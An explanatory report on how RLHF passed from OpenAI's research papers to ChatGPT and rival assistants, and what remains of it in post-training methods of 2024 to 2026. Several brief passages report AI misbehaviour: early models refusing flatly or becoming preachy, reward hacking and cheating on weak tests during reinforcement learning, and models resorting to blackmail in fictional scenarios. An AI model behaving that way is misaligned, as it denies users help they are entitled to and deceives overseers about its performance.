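These replications suggest that reading the papers was not enough to get RLHF working well. A company that succeeded early had probably studied the code, hired someone with experience, or spent months rediscovering the details. For closed products, outsiders cannot tell which. Christiano recalls that the 2019 project required "significant infrastructure" for handling large language models, which the team built while others at OpenAI were working on GPT-2. The InstructGPT and ChatGPT teams may well have reused some of it, which someone with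 access to OpenAI's private repositories could check.

### Who ran the team

Staff records are the best substitute for those repositories. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano describes who led the work at OpenAI. Amodei managed Christiano during the first experiments. Geoffrey Irving led the team that moved on to language models, and Christiano took over that team when Irving left for DeepMind. After the 2020 paper, some of the team began working on production. Ryan Lowe ended up leading that effort, which became a separate team. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike took over the original team.

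Christiano wrote this after ChatGPT's success, but earlier documents confirm much of it. A 2018 paper by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, which continued the Atari work by adding human demonstrations to the comparisons, lists Irving and Amodei at OpenAI and Leike still at DeepMind. In a note in their summarisation paper, Stiennon and colleagues call the work a project of OpenAI's "Reflection team", name Christiano as the lead, and say that Lowe and Chelsea Voss worked on it full-time for most of its duration. In March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT as a project of the "Alignment team", with Lowe and Leike as leads, and gave Christiano's new affiliation as the Alignment Research Center. The podcaster Daniel Filan, introducing an interview with Christiano in December 2021, also said that Christiano had come to run OpenAI's language model alignment team.

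The earlier documents do not mention a separate production team. The closest evidence on this point is that Lowe and Leike signed OpenAI's January 2022 announcement of the product models. The people who called InstructGPT an application of alignment research were therefore the leaders of the alignment team, who had good reason to want the credit.

Lowe's career is the most direct connection between a paper and a product. Lowe worked full-time on the 2020 summarization research, led the effort to put the method into production, co-led InstructGPT, and appears in ChatGPT's credits. The main alternative to the claim that the products descend from the papers is that product staff reinvented RLHF without knowing about the research. Staff records all but rule this out for OpenAI, because the people who built its instruction models had earlier developed RLHF for summaries.

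### Names in ChatGPT's credits

OpenAI ended the ChatGPT post with a list of 87 names. This table compares it with the author lists of seven papers:

| Paper | Authors | Also in ChatGPT's credits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and Atari, 2017 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Atari with demonstrations, 2018 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| GPT-2, 2019 | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Summaries, 2020 | 9 | 3 | 33% |
| Books, 2021 | 7 | 3 | 43% |
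| WebGPT, 2021 | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 20 | 10 | 50% |

Counting the people named in both the InstructGPT paper and the ChatGPT credits takes some judgement. The paper lists an Xu Jiang and the credits list a Roger Jiang. They are almost certainly the same person, because the InstructGPT announcement thanks "Roger Jiang" where the paper has Xu. A program that matched names exactly would miss him and Carroll Wainwright, whose middle initial appears only in the paper, and would find eight shared names instead of ten. The paper also lists an Alex Ray, and the credits an Alex Gray. If one of those is a misprint, the number rises to 11.

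The rising share partly reflects a research group moving steadily towards a product, but staff turnover would produce the same pattern. The 2017 authors had five years to leave before ChatGPT came out, while the InstructGPT authors had eight months. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had all left by then, Amodei to co-found Anthropic. Half of the 2017 authors had never worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper. Leike, the only one of the six in the credits, was at DeepMind at the time.

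A name missing from the credits is very weak evidence that a person's work had no influence. The zero for 2019 is the clearest example. Ziegler's team adapted the method to large language models that year, and an unbroken chain of references links their paper to ChatGPT, yet none of its eight authors is in the credits. The most striking absence is Jeff Wu, an author of all five language-model papers in the table, from GPT-2 in 2019 to InstructGPT in 2022.

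Comparing each paper with the next one gives a better picture of how knowledge passed along:

- Three of the 2017 authors (Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown) also wrote the 2019 paper.
- Six of the nine authors of the 2020 paper had worked on the one from 2019.
- Six of the seven authors of the book paper had worked on the summaries of 2020, and Leike was the seventh.
- Five of those seven went on to InstructGPT.
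- Ten of the InstructGPT authors are in ChatGPT's credits.

So the method could pass from person to person from the papers to the products, even though hardly anyone worked on it throughout. Long Ouyang comes closest. He is an author of all four papers from the 2020 summarization paper to InstructGPT, and he is listed in the ChatGPT credits.

Some overlap would have occurred anyway, because OpenAI was a fairly small company and the credits list 87 people. If it had 350 employees, a number chosen only for illustration, the credits would cover a quarter of them, and 20 employees picked at random would include about five from the list. InstructGPT has ten, twice as many, which suggests a connection but is much weaker evidence than "half the authors" implies. The overlap is stronger evidence when combined with what is known about particular people, such as Lowe.

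Of the 87 people in the credits, 17 had written at least one of the seven papers. OpenAI did not state anyone's role, so the list may well include people who built the website, ran the computers or pretrained GPT-3.5, as well as those who trained the model.

The first 12 names look like a core team, with everyone else listed after them. Schulman comes first, and the next 11 run alphabetically by first name, from Barret Zoph to Shengjia Zhao. Arun Vijayvergiya, who comes next, breaks that order. Of the 12, Schulman, Hilton and Christina Kim had worked on WebGPT, and Schulman and Hilton had also worked on InstructGPT. None of the 12 had written any of the papers from 2017 to 2020. Seven of the ten InstructGPT authors appear between the 31st name and the 49th.

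That arrangement fits Schulman's account, in which a chat project that grew out of WebGPT later merged with the work on instruction models. It also suggests that more than one safety team took RLHF from robots to ChatGPT. The safety researchers' successors were certainly involved, and their data and methods went into the product. But the people at the top of the list seem to have come mostly from elsewhere in the company and adopted a method already in regular use there.

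The credits are also selective about labellers and trainers. In the InstructGPT announcement, OpenAI thanked its labellers, "without whom this project would not have been possible", but the ChatGPT credits list does not mention the human trainers as a group.

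## Did other companies reach the practice independently?

No major developer appears to have invented RLHF on its own. Anthropic and DeepMind employed people who had worked on it since the early experiments, and both trained chatbots with it before ChatGPT came out. Google, Meta and Alibaba presented RLHF chatbots only afterwards. Google and Meta had already used human judgements to improve chatbots, but by a different method, and those systems come closest to an independent discovery.

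### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, had worked on the RLHF papers from the 2017 experiments to the 2020 work on summarization. Tom Brown, who co-wrote two of those papers, and Amanda Askell, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, also moved to Anthropic.

Askell, Bai and colleagues published Anthropic's first paper on assistants, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, in December 2021. It did not yet use reinforcement learning. They first put 14 invented conversations with a helpful assistant in front of the user's message, and a 52-billion-parameter model then behaved much like that assistant without further training. They also compared imitation with preference modelling, their name for training a reward model. The preference models were clearly better at distinguishing good outputs from bad on tasks where quality is a matter of degree, such as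 summarising. The two methods did about equally well on tasks where an output could only pass or fail.

Askell and colleagues used the summary comparisons that OpenAI had released in one of their tests. They also described preference models as a component for RLHF, citing the 2017 experiments. Because human comparisons are expensive, they first trained the preference models on public signs of approval, such as votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit. This step, which they called preference model pretraining, reduced the number of human comparisons needed.

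The reinforcement learning followed in April 2022 with *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Some asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and chose the more harmful reply, because Anthropic also wanted to explore how the model could fail. They made about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm.

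The last 22,000 comparisons came from a faster cycle. For about five weeks, the researchers retrained the preference model and the assistant roughly once a week, then gave the new assistant to the crowdworkers. They did this because a preference model trained on few excellent replies is bad at ranking them. To check that the cycle helped, they trained two assistants on equal amounts of data, one using only the first batch of comparisons and the other using an even mixture of early and late batches. Crowdworkers preferred the assistant trained on the mixture.

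Crowdworkers also preferred the final assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. On standard academic tests, RLHF lowered the scores of small models. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher after RLHF when the prompt contained no solved examples, and about the same when it did. These results look more favourable than OpenAI's with InstructGPT, whose scores fell on several tests, but the two companies mostly used different tests. Anthropic's main set included neither translation nor questions about a supplied passage, where InstructGPT's scores had fallen most.

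Collecting the worse replies caused problems. Some early versions told users to seek therapy at any sign of displeasure. The model could learn from the data what to avoid but not how to answer a harmful request thoughtfully, so a flat refusal scored very well.

Anthropic's method clearly came from OpenAI's. Bai and colleagues wrote that they followed the approach of Stiennon's team, and they kept an arbitrary part of it. They used the preference model's score directly as the reward, saying that there was "no good reason" to do so and that earlier work had done the same. A team working independently might have made this simple choice too, but it would not have explained it by pointing to earlier work.

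Anthropic's assistant and InstructGPT are better described as two branches of the 2020 work on summaries than as a copy and its original. The InstructGPT paper had come out only a month before Anthropic's. Anthropic also skipped supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations, and its preference models had up to 52 billion parameters, compared with 6 billion at OpenAI.

### What Constitutional AI replaced

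In December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Anthropic published a method that used AI feedback for part of the training. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model that Anthropic had trained by RLHF only to be helpful. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers had the model criticise its reply against a written principle and then rewrite it. They repeated this up to four times for each prompt, drawing at random from 16 principles, and used the rewritten replies for supervised fine-tuning.

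The fine-tuned model then generated two replies to each provocative prompt, and another model chose between them. One principle was to choose the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The preference model was trained on 182,831 of these AI judgements and 135,296 human judgements of helpfulness, and the reinforcement learning proceeded as before.

AI feedback replaced the human labels for harm, but people still wrote the principles, judged helpfulness and wrote 42,496 of the provocative prompts. The reward model was trained on both human and AI comparisons, about 57% of them from AI, so the result is only partly RLHF in the strict sense.

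Crowdworkers found the new assistant less harmful than equally helpful ones trained on human labels. But the comparison favoured the new assistant. When Anthropic collected the human labels, it asked only about harm, which taught the older assistants to dodge sensitive questions. In the new tests, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer replies that explained an objection over replies that dodged. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a better definition of a good reply, which Anthropic could also have given to the human labellers.

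Over-optimisation still occurred after the change of judge. With too much training, the assistant became preachy and added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers.

Anthropic released its assistant Claude on 14 March 2023, after testing it for a few months with companies such as Notion and Quora. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) describes it as based on the company's research into "helpful, honest, and harmless AI systems". The model card for Claude 2, from July 2023, lists both RLHF and Constitutional AI as methods used to train that model and its predecessors.

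### DeepMind's Sparrow

DeepMind had known about RLHF from the beginning, since three of its researchers co-wrote the 2017 paper. It later hired Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's move from games to text. In March 2022 DeepMind published GopherCite, a model trained with human preferences to support its answers with quotations. Six months later, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) described Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web. Irving was one of three supervisors of the work.

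Sparrow had 23 rules, including bans on claiming to have feelings and on offering financial advice. Human raters picked the best of several replies and, in a separate task, tried to trick the chatbot into breaking a single rule they had been given. DeepMind trained one set of reward models to predict the raters' preferences and another model to estimate the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule. It then used reinforcement learning to raise the combined score, with a KL penalty. The algorithm was A2C (advantage actor-critic) instead of PPO.

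On factual questions, raters judged 78% of the answers given with evidence to be both plausible and supported by that evidence. When raters tried to make the best version break a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time. That version also wrote eight candidate replies and showed the highest-scoring one, so its results were not due to reinforcement learning alone.

Training Sparrow only on preferences made people like its replies much more but also made it break rules more often. Sparrow did not improve on some rules for which DeepMind had collected less data, including those against giving medical and legal advice.

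Glaese and colleagues credited Stiennon's team for the cycle of collecting data and retraining, and compared their own reinforcement learning with Anthropic's. So by September 2022, DeepMind was drawing on its own experience, a former OpenAI researcher, and papers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Google's own route

Google's main AI research group worked separately from DeepMind until 2023 and trained its chatbots differently. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to label whether each reply was sensible, specific to the conversation and interesting, instead of comparing replies. Other workers checked replies against a list of safety objectives.

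The language model learned to predict these labels as well as to write replies. When a user typed something, LaMDA wrote several candidates, discarded those that seemed unsafe and ranked the rest by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where each P is the predicted probability that crowdworkers would apply the label. In an invented example, a dull reply with probabilities of 0.95, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 3.15. A livelier one with 0.85, 0.7 and 0.5 scores 3.75 and wins, although it is a little less likely to make sense.

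Google also used the predicted labels in training, to filter 2.5 million turns of dialogue down to 800,000, and fine-tuned LaMDA on those. It was therefore using a model trained to predict human judgments to improve a chatbot, which is most of the idea behind RLHF. But it used neither comparisons nor reinforcement learning.

Thoppilan and colleagues traced LaMDA's methods mostly to earlier chatbots. Generating several replies and ranking them came from Meena, an earlier Google system, and the safety filter followed similar filters in earlier dialogue research. They mentioned OpenAI's WebGPT, but only as a system that learned to imitate people, and left out its reward model. This is weak evidence that OpenAI's work on rewards had little influence on them.

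Google changed course within 14 months. It began opening Bard to the public on 21 March 2023, and *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023) called it "an early experiment". According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT*, Bard ran on a new version of LaMDA that Google had fine-tuned with RLHF. The article also reported that Google had worked on Bard for "a few months" and would not share many details.

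If the article used "RLHF" in the strict sense, Google added reinforcement learning to LaMDA sometime between January 2022 and March 2023. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the idea came from DeepMind, OpenAI's papers or new staff. Google had access to all three, so it is very unlikely to have invented the practice independently at that point.

Google was clearer about Gemini, the family of models it introduced in December 2023 after merging its research group with DeepMind. The Gemini technical report describes supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF with a reward model. To create safety data, Google used a method loosely inspired by Constitutional AI, with its own content policies instead of Anthropic's principles.

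### Meta

Meta also started with a simpler kind of feedback. For BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot from August 2022, it collected yes-or-no reactions to each reply and suggestions for a better one. Glaese and colleagues noted that Meta did not use comparisons between replies or reinforcement learning.

By July 2023, Meta was describing RLHF in more detail than any of its competitors. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) began with supervised fine-tuning on 27,540 examples. They found that the model's own replies were often as good as those people had written, so they put more effort into collecting comparisons of replies. They collected 1,418,091, almost nine times as many as Anthropic had reported in 2022.

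Meta's annotators chose between two replies and also stated how much better their choice was. The reward models learned from both pieces of information. For each comparison, the loss was

−log σ( r_chosen − r_rejected − m )

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula and m is a margin that grows with the strength of the preference. When m is zero, this is the loss that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Suppose the chosen reply leads by 1 point. The loss is then 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with an illustrative margin of 1, so training pushes the two scores further apart when people see a big difference.

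There were two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. During reinforcement learning, the safety score took priority if it fell below 0.15 or the prompt looked risky.

Meta produced five successive versions, which it called RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Until V4 it used only rejection sampling, in which the model is trained on its own highest-scoring replies, and it added PPO after that. Most of the versions were therefore not RLHF in the strict sense. During the rejection sampling stage, the third version was trained only on replies from the second and became worse at writing rhymes, so Meta added the best replies from all earlier versions to the training data.

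Llama 2 shares no authors with the seven papers from the 2017 experiments to InstructGPT, but there is unusually good evidence that Meta adopted the method from them. Touvron and colleagues credited Stiennon's team for the reinforcement learning and Ouyang's for the loss. A company that had discovered the method independently might also cite this work, but it would not have used the data that Meta did. Meta trained its first reward models on public comparisons, including sets from OpenAI and Anthropic, while it was still collecting its own. It kept the public sets in the final mixture and trained its safety model on all of Anthropic's comparisons about harm.

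The researchers also admitted that many of them had at first preferred supervised examples and thought of reinforcement learning as "a somewhat shadowy field" with a reputation for instability. They ended up calling it highly effective, particularly for its cost and speed. Their praise carries more weight because many of them had started out doubtful.

Some of Meta's practice did come from earlier work by one of the project's leaders, Thomas Scialom. For training on the highest-scoring replies, the paper cites his 2020 work alongside related work from Anthropic.

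### Alibaba

The Chinese company Alibaba published its *Qwen Technical Report* in September 2023. This report, too, shares no authors with the seven papers. Alibaba trained its chat models with supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and PPO.

Two details connect this recipe to particular laboratories. Alibaba first trained its reward model on a large, general set of comparisons and called this preference model pretraining, the name Anthropic had used. It also mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning to protect the model's other skills, as OpenAI had done for InstructGPT. A team working independently might have come up with one of these steps, but it is unlikely to have come up with both and also chosen Anthropic's name. Alibaba must have learned from the publications, which would explain the similarities even if no staff had moved between the companies.

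### Discoveries and adoptions

| Developer and system | Published or released | Method | Staff link to the earlier papers | Main source credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, LaMDA | January 2022 | Labels for single replies, filtering and ranking | None evident | Google's Meena |
| Anthropic, research assistant | April 2022 | RLHF with PPO | Amodei, Brown, Askell | Stiennon and colleagues |
| Meta, BlenderBot 3 | August 2022 | Yes-or-no feedback and suggested replies | None evident | Meta's earlier chatbots |
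| DeepMind, Sparrow | September 2022 | RLHF with A2C, plus rules | Irving; DeepMind's part in the 2017 paper | Stiennon and colleagues; Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Constitutional AI | December 2022 | Reinforcement learning on human and AI comparisons | Amodei, Brown, Askell | Anthropic's April paper |
| Google, Bard | March 2023 | RLHF, without details | Unknown | None known |
| Meta, Llama 2 | July 2023 | Rejection sampling, then PPO | None evident | Stiennon and colleagues; Ouyang and colleagues |
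| Alibaba, Qwen | September 2023 | RLHF with PPO | None evident | Anthropic; OpenAI |
| Google, Gemini | December 2023 | RLHF | Merger with DeepMind | Anthropic, for safety data |

None of these five developers, counting Google and DeepMind separately, discovered RLHF independently. Anthropic and DeepMind continued work that their own people had helped start. Meta and Alibaba adopted it from papers and public data, and Google has not disclosed how it came to adopt it. Author lists can miss people who changed jobs without being named on a paper, so "none evident" is a weaker claim than "none". The table would also omit any company that worked out the method alone and kept it secret.

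LaMDA and BlenderBot 3 are better candidates for independent development, though of a broader practice: collecting judgements of chatbots' replies and training on them. Google and Meta were already doing this without following OpenAI's line of research. Neither had extended it to reinforcement learning against a reward model by the time ChatGPT appeared.

Anthropic and DeepMind described their RLHF chatbots in publications before ChatGPT launched, so its success cannot explain why they chose the method, although neither had opened a chatbot to the general public by then. The other three companies presented their first RLHF systems between about four and ten months after the launch.

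ChatGPT's success probably influenced those three, although the order of events alone does not prove it. The InstructGPT paper had been public since March 2022, and a company that started work soon after reading it could easily have needed a year. There is slightly more evidence for Meta. Touvron and colleagues wrote that their chat model took "several months" of work, which would put the start around the beginning of 2023, and they presented it as an open substitute for products such as ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

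## How much of the published method is in the assistants of 2026?

Companies still train assistants with reinforcement learning, and Anthropic still pays people to say which outputs they prefer. But OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose enough to show whether they trained their newest models with the procedure OpenAI published for InstructGPT. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, disclose more. Their reports from 2024 and 2025 show that they kept some parts of the method and replaced others.

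Lambert calls RLHF "just one piece of post-training", the training that follows pretraining. He divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is right. RLHF and closely related methods belong to preference fine-tuning, which mostly affects style and qualities that are hard to measure.

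### Training on comparisons without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the language model to the comparisons directly. Rafailov, Sharma, Mitchell and colleagues at Stanford University introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Their derivation starts from the formula for an ideal RLHF model:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible replies to prompt x add up to one. Nobody can calculate it, because there are far too many replies. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

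r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two replies to the same prompt, so the shared term β · log Z(x) cancels. If people preferred reply A to reply B, the loss is therefore

−log σ( β · log( π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x) ) − β · log( π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x) ) )

where σ is the logistic function. This is the usual loss for a reward model, except that the score is now β times the logarithm of how much more likely the reply has become since training began. Minimising it fits a reward to the comparisons and produces the best model for that reward at the same time.

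Before training, the two models are identical, so both scores are zero. The predicted chance that people prefer A is then 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes A four times as likely and B a quarter as likely, the difference in scores is 0.1 × ln 16, or about 0.28. The predicted chance rises to 57% and the loss falls to 0.56.

DPO has the same objective as RLHF, but the two methods don't always produce the same model. The derivation assumes that the Bradley–Terry formula describes people's choices, that the comparisons cover the possible replies well, and that training reaches the optimum. In practice, DPO usually learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while in RLHF the reward model scores new replies that the language model writes during training. DPO can therefore make an unusual reply more likely even though no person or model has judged it.

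This replacement, DPO, descends from RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues started from RLHF's objective, kept its KL penalty and tested their method on OpenAI's Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. The models were small, with at most about 6 billion parameters.

Meta used DPO on a much larger scale for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators compared replies, and Meta fitted a reward model to their choices. Over several rounds, Meta used the reward model to select good replies for supervised fine-tuning, then trained the language model on the comparisons with DPO. It had also tried reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO, but found that DPO needed less computing for large models and did better, especially at following instructions.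 Llama 3's training included human comparisons, a reward model and a KL penalty, but it was not RLHF in the strict sense because the last step was not reinforcement learning.

### PPO without the second network

Developers who kept reinforcement learning often replaced PPO. The extra network that predicts rewards for PPO is typically about as large as the language model itself. Shao, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek removed it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's reward is compared with the group's average:

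advantage of answer i = (r_i − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model answers a question eight times. Two answers are correct and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be 2.65, so training reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rare. If all eight were right or all eight wrong, the model would learn nothing from the question.

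GRPO keeps PPO's limit on how far one round of updates can push a token's probability. It also keeps the KL penalty, but adds it to the loss instead of subtracting it from each reward. Shao and colleagues drew 64 answers per question and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%. A learned reward model scored the answers in that experiment, so GRPO and checkable rewards are separate inventions, though developers often use them together.

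GRPO inherits much from PPO, which was a general algorithm for robots and games before OpenAI used it for RLHF. A developer's use of GRPO is therefore weak evidence that its method came from research on human feedback. By November 2026, Lambert was also covering several newer variants, including group sequence policy optimization and clipped importance sampling policy optimization.

### Rewards from checkable answers

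DeepSeek made checkable rewards famous in January 2025 with *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model, with no supervised fine-tuning. A program compared the final answers to mathematics problems with the known ones and ran the code written for coding problems on test cases. The model was also rewarded for putting its reasoning between the required markers.

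R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, and its reasoning grew longer without anyone demonstrating how to reason. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models at this stage because large-scale reinforcement learning tends to exploit their mistakes. A program that compares two numbers is much harder to exploit, although a model can still cheat when test cases are weak.

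Checkable rewards, such as the score in an Atari game, are older than rewards based on human comparisons and were not derived from them. Once language models could solve some mathematics and programming problems by themselves, developers could return to checkable rewards for those subjects. Research on RLHF helped show that reinforcement learning could improve a large pretrained model without ruining it, so it may still have contributed experience and software.

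R1-Zero was hard to read and mixed languages, so it was not a good chat assistant. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added supervised fine-tuning and a last round of reinforcement learning that used checkable rewards for reasoning and learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. In a longer account published in *Nature* in September 2025, the researchers said they had trained the helpfulness reward model on about 66,000 pairs of replies judged by an earlier DeepSeek model. They used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the round's 1,700 steps, because longer training led the model to exploit them. Over-optimisation was therefore still a problem, even though the researchers had replaced the human judges and PPO.

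Alibaba kept more of the original method. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes using GRPO on 3,995 problems with checkable answers, followed by a general stage with three kinds of reward. Some rewards came from fixed rules, and some from a model that compared replies with a reference answer. For requests with no reference answer, Alibaba used a reward model trained on human preferences, which is RLHF in the strict sense, although most of the training process is not.

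### AI judges and written principles

Lambert explains that people were the only practical source of good replies and reliable judgements until models improved. AI feedback is far cheaper than human feedback, and developers can change its standards by editing a text instead of retraining a workforce. Anthropic used it for part of the training in its 2022 Constitutional AI paper.

OpenAI published its own version in *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024), which describes the safety training of its o-series reasoning models. The researchers gave a model the text of a safety policy and had it reason about how the policy applied to a request. Another model, also given the policy, graded the results, and the best became examples for supervised fine-tuning. The researchers removed the policy's text from these examples so that the trained model had to learn its content. The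 grader then supplied rewards during reinforcement learning. People wrote the policy but did not have to write or label the replies.

AI feedback keeps the structure of RLHF, in which one model's judgements train another, but changes the source of those judgements. Human influence moves from thousands of separate choices to a written text, plus whatever the AI judge learned from human feedback in its own training. The likely errors also change, since contractors can get tired or take shortcuts, while an AI judge may apply the same misreading of a rule to every reply. Developers have since made the standards more specific, and Lambert covers rubrics written for individual prompts as a form of AI feedback.

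Another technique, on-policy distillation, uses no preference score. The model being trained writes a reply, and a stronger teacher model computes which tokens were likely at each position. The method combines training on the model's own text, as in reinforcement learning, with the older practice of training a small network to imitate a large one. Neither part came from work on human comparisons, though the teacher may have been trained with RLHF.

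### What remains of the four parts

The KL penalty has survived in DPO, where it is built into the loss, but it has weakened elsewhere. DeepSeek gave it a weight of only 0.001 for R1 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the model could drift a long way in stages. In March 2025, researchers led by the Chinese company ByteDance dropped the penalty in DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO. They argued that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway.

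That argument makes sense for checkable answers, because a program that checks answers will reject gibberish. But with a learned reward, drifting further from the starting model makes over-optimisation more likely. Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so doubling the gain in reward takes about four times the divergence.

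| Part of the 2022 method | Open-weight models, 2024–25 | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | Kept by Meta and Alibaba; AI judgements at DeepSeek | Anthropic uses human preferences; OpenAI undisclosed |
| Learned reward model | Kept for open-ended requests; programs check mathematics and code | Undisclosed |
| PPO | Replaced by DPO or GRPO | Undisclosed |
| KL penalty | Built into DPO; weak or absent in some reasoning training | Undisclosed |

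The middle column covers only Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and DAPO, and newer models from the same companies may differ.

### What the newest documents disclose

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In the training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its reasoning models are "trained to reason through reinforcement learning" and that reasoning helps them follow its policies. The section doesn't mention human comparisons, a reward model, PPO or a KL penalty. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI attributed some of Astra's better behaviour to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning", but didn't say whether people, models or programs did the grading.

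European law requires a separate account of training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company and its vendors create data, and that experienced professionals helped produce examples of real office work. OpenAI may also train on conversations from ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, subject to users' settings. Earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, generated some of the training data. Other models may have written examples for instruction following and safety, work that contractors did for InstructGPT. The official form covers where data came from, not how the developer used it, so the lack of any reference to a reward model is almost no evidence of whether OpenAI used one.

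Anthropic gives a little more detail about people and less about method. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, says that crowd workers help to improve the company's models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". After pretraining, the model went through "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" to align its behaviour with Claude's constitution, which describes the values Anthropic wants the model to have. The card also has a section on cheating in reinforcement learning environments, which confirms that the company used reinforcement learning. But the training section does not say whether the workers' preferences train a reward model, feed a method such as DPO or serve only to test finished models.

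The phrase about crowd workers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a company can carry such a sentence from one release to the next without checking that it still describes the latest model. The same words appear in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, from 2025, and in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found "no meaningful differences" between the training section of that model's card and those of earlier models. The standard description had stayed the same even though Anthropic wrote, in the post on its Alignment Science Blog about models that resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios, that it had "significantly updated" its safety training since Claude 4.

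| Document | On human judgements | On the training method |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT paper, 2022 | About 40 contractors; rankings for 33,000 prompts | PPO, a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a KL weight of 0.02 |
| GPT-6 Astra system card (OpenAI) | Nothing in the training section | "trained to reason through reinforcement learning" |
| GPT-6 Astra data summary (OpenAI) | "OpenAI and our vendors create data" | Not covered by the form |
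| Claude Fable 5.1 system card (Anthropic) | "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" | "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" |

Anthropic (2026) says on its Transparency Hub that the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include "user data from feedback or bug reports". This could mean that users' ratings affect training, or only that Anthropic keeps the conversations users attach to a complaint.

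Disclosure has declined even since 2025. The Claude 4 card listed "data provided by data-labeling services and paid contractors" among its training data, according to the *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models. The equivalent passage for Fable 5.1 mentions only "public and private datasets", which might include the same material. The Stanford researchers gave Anthropic no points for disclosing its sources of human-made data, its instructions to workers, or their pay and location. Anthropic told them that it used its own teams and outside vendors, and that further details were proprietary. It had published instructions for its early work on RLHF, but the researchers could not tell whether those instructions still applied. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods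 of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as undisclosed.

Google described its method in somewhat more detail in its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5. It named supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning as stages. It said it had devoted more computing to reinforcement learning and put more emphasis on checkable rewards and on rewards produced by models. It did not report how many human comparisons it had collected.

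Competition could explain the secrecy of OpenAI and Anthropic even if both still use RLHF. In 2022 they were publishing research on a method that few rivals used. By 2026 post-training accounted for much of the difference between products. The documents show that both companies still use reinforcement learning and that Anthropic still collects human preferences. They do not show whether either company has kept the reward model, the defining part of RLHF.

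### The flattering update to GPT-4o

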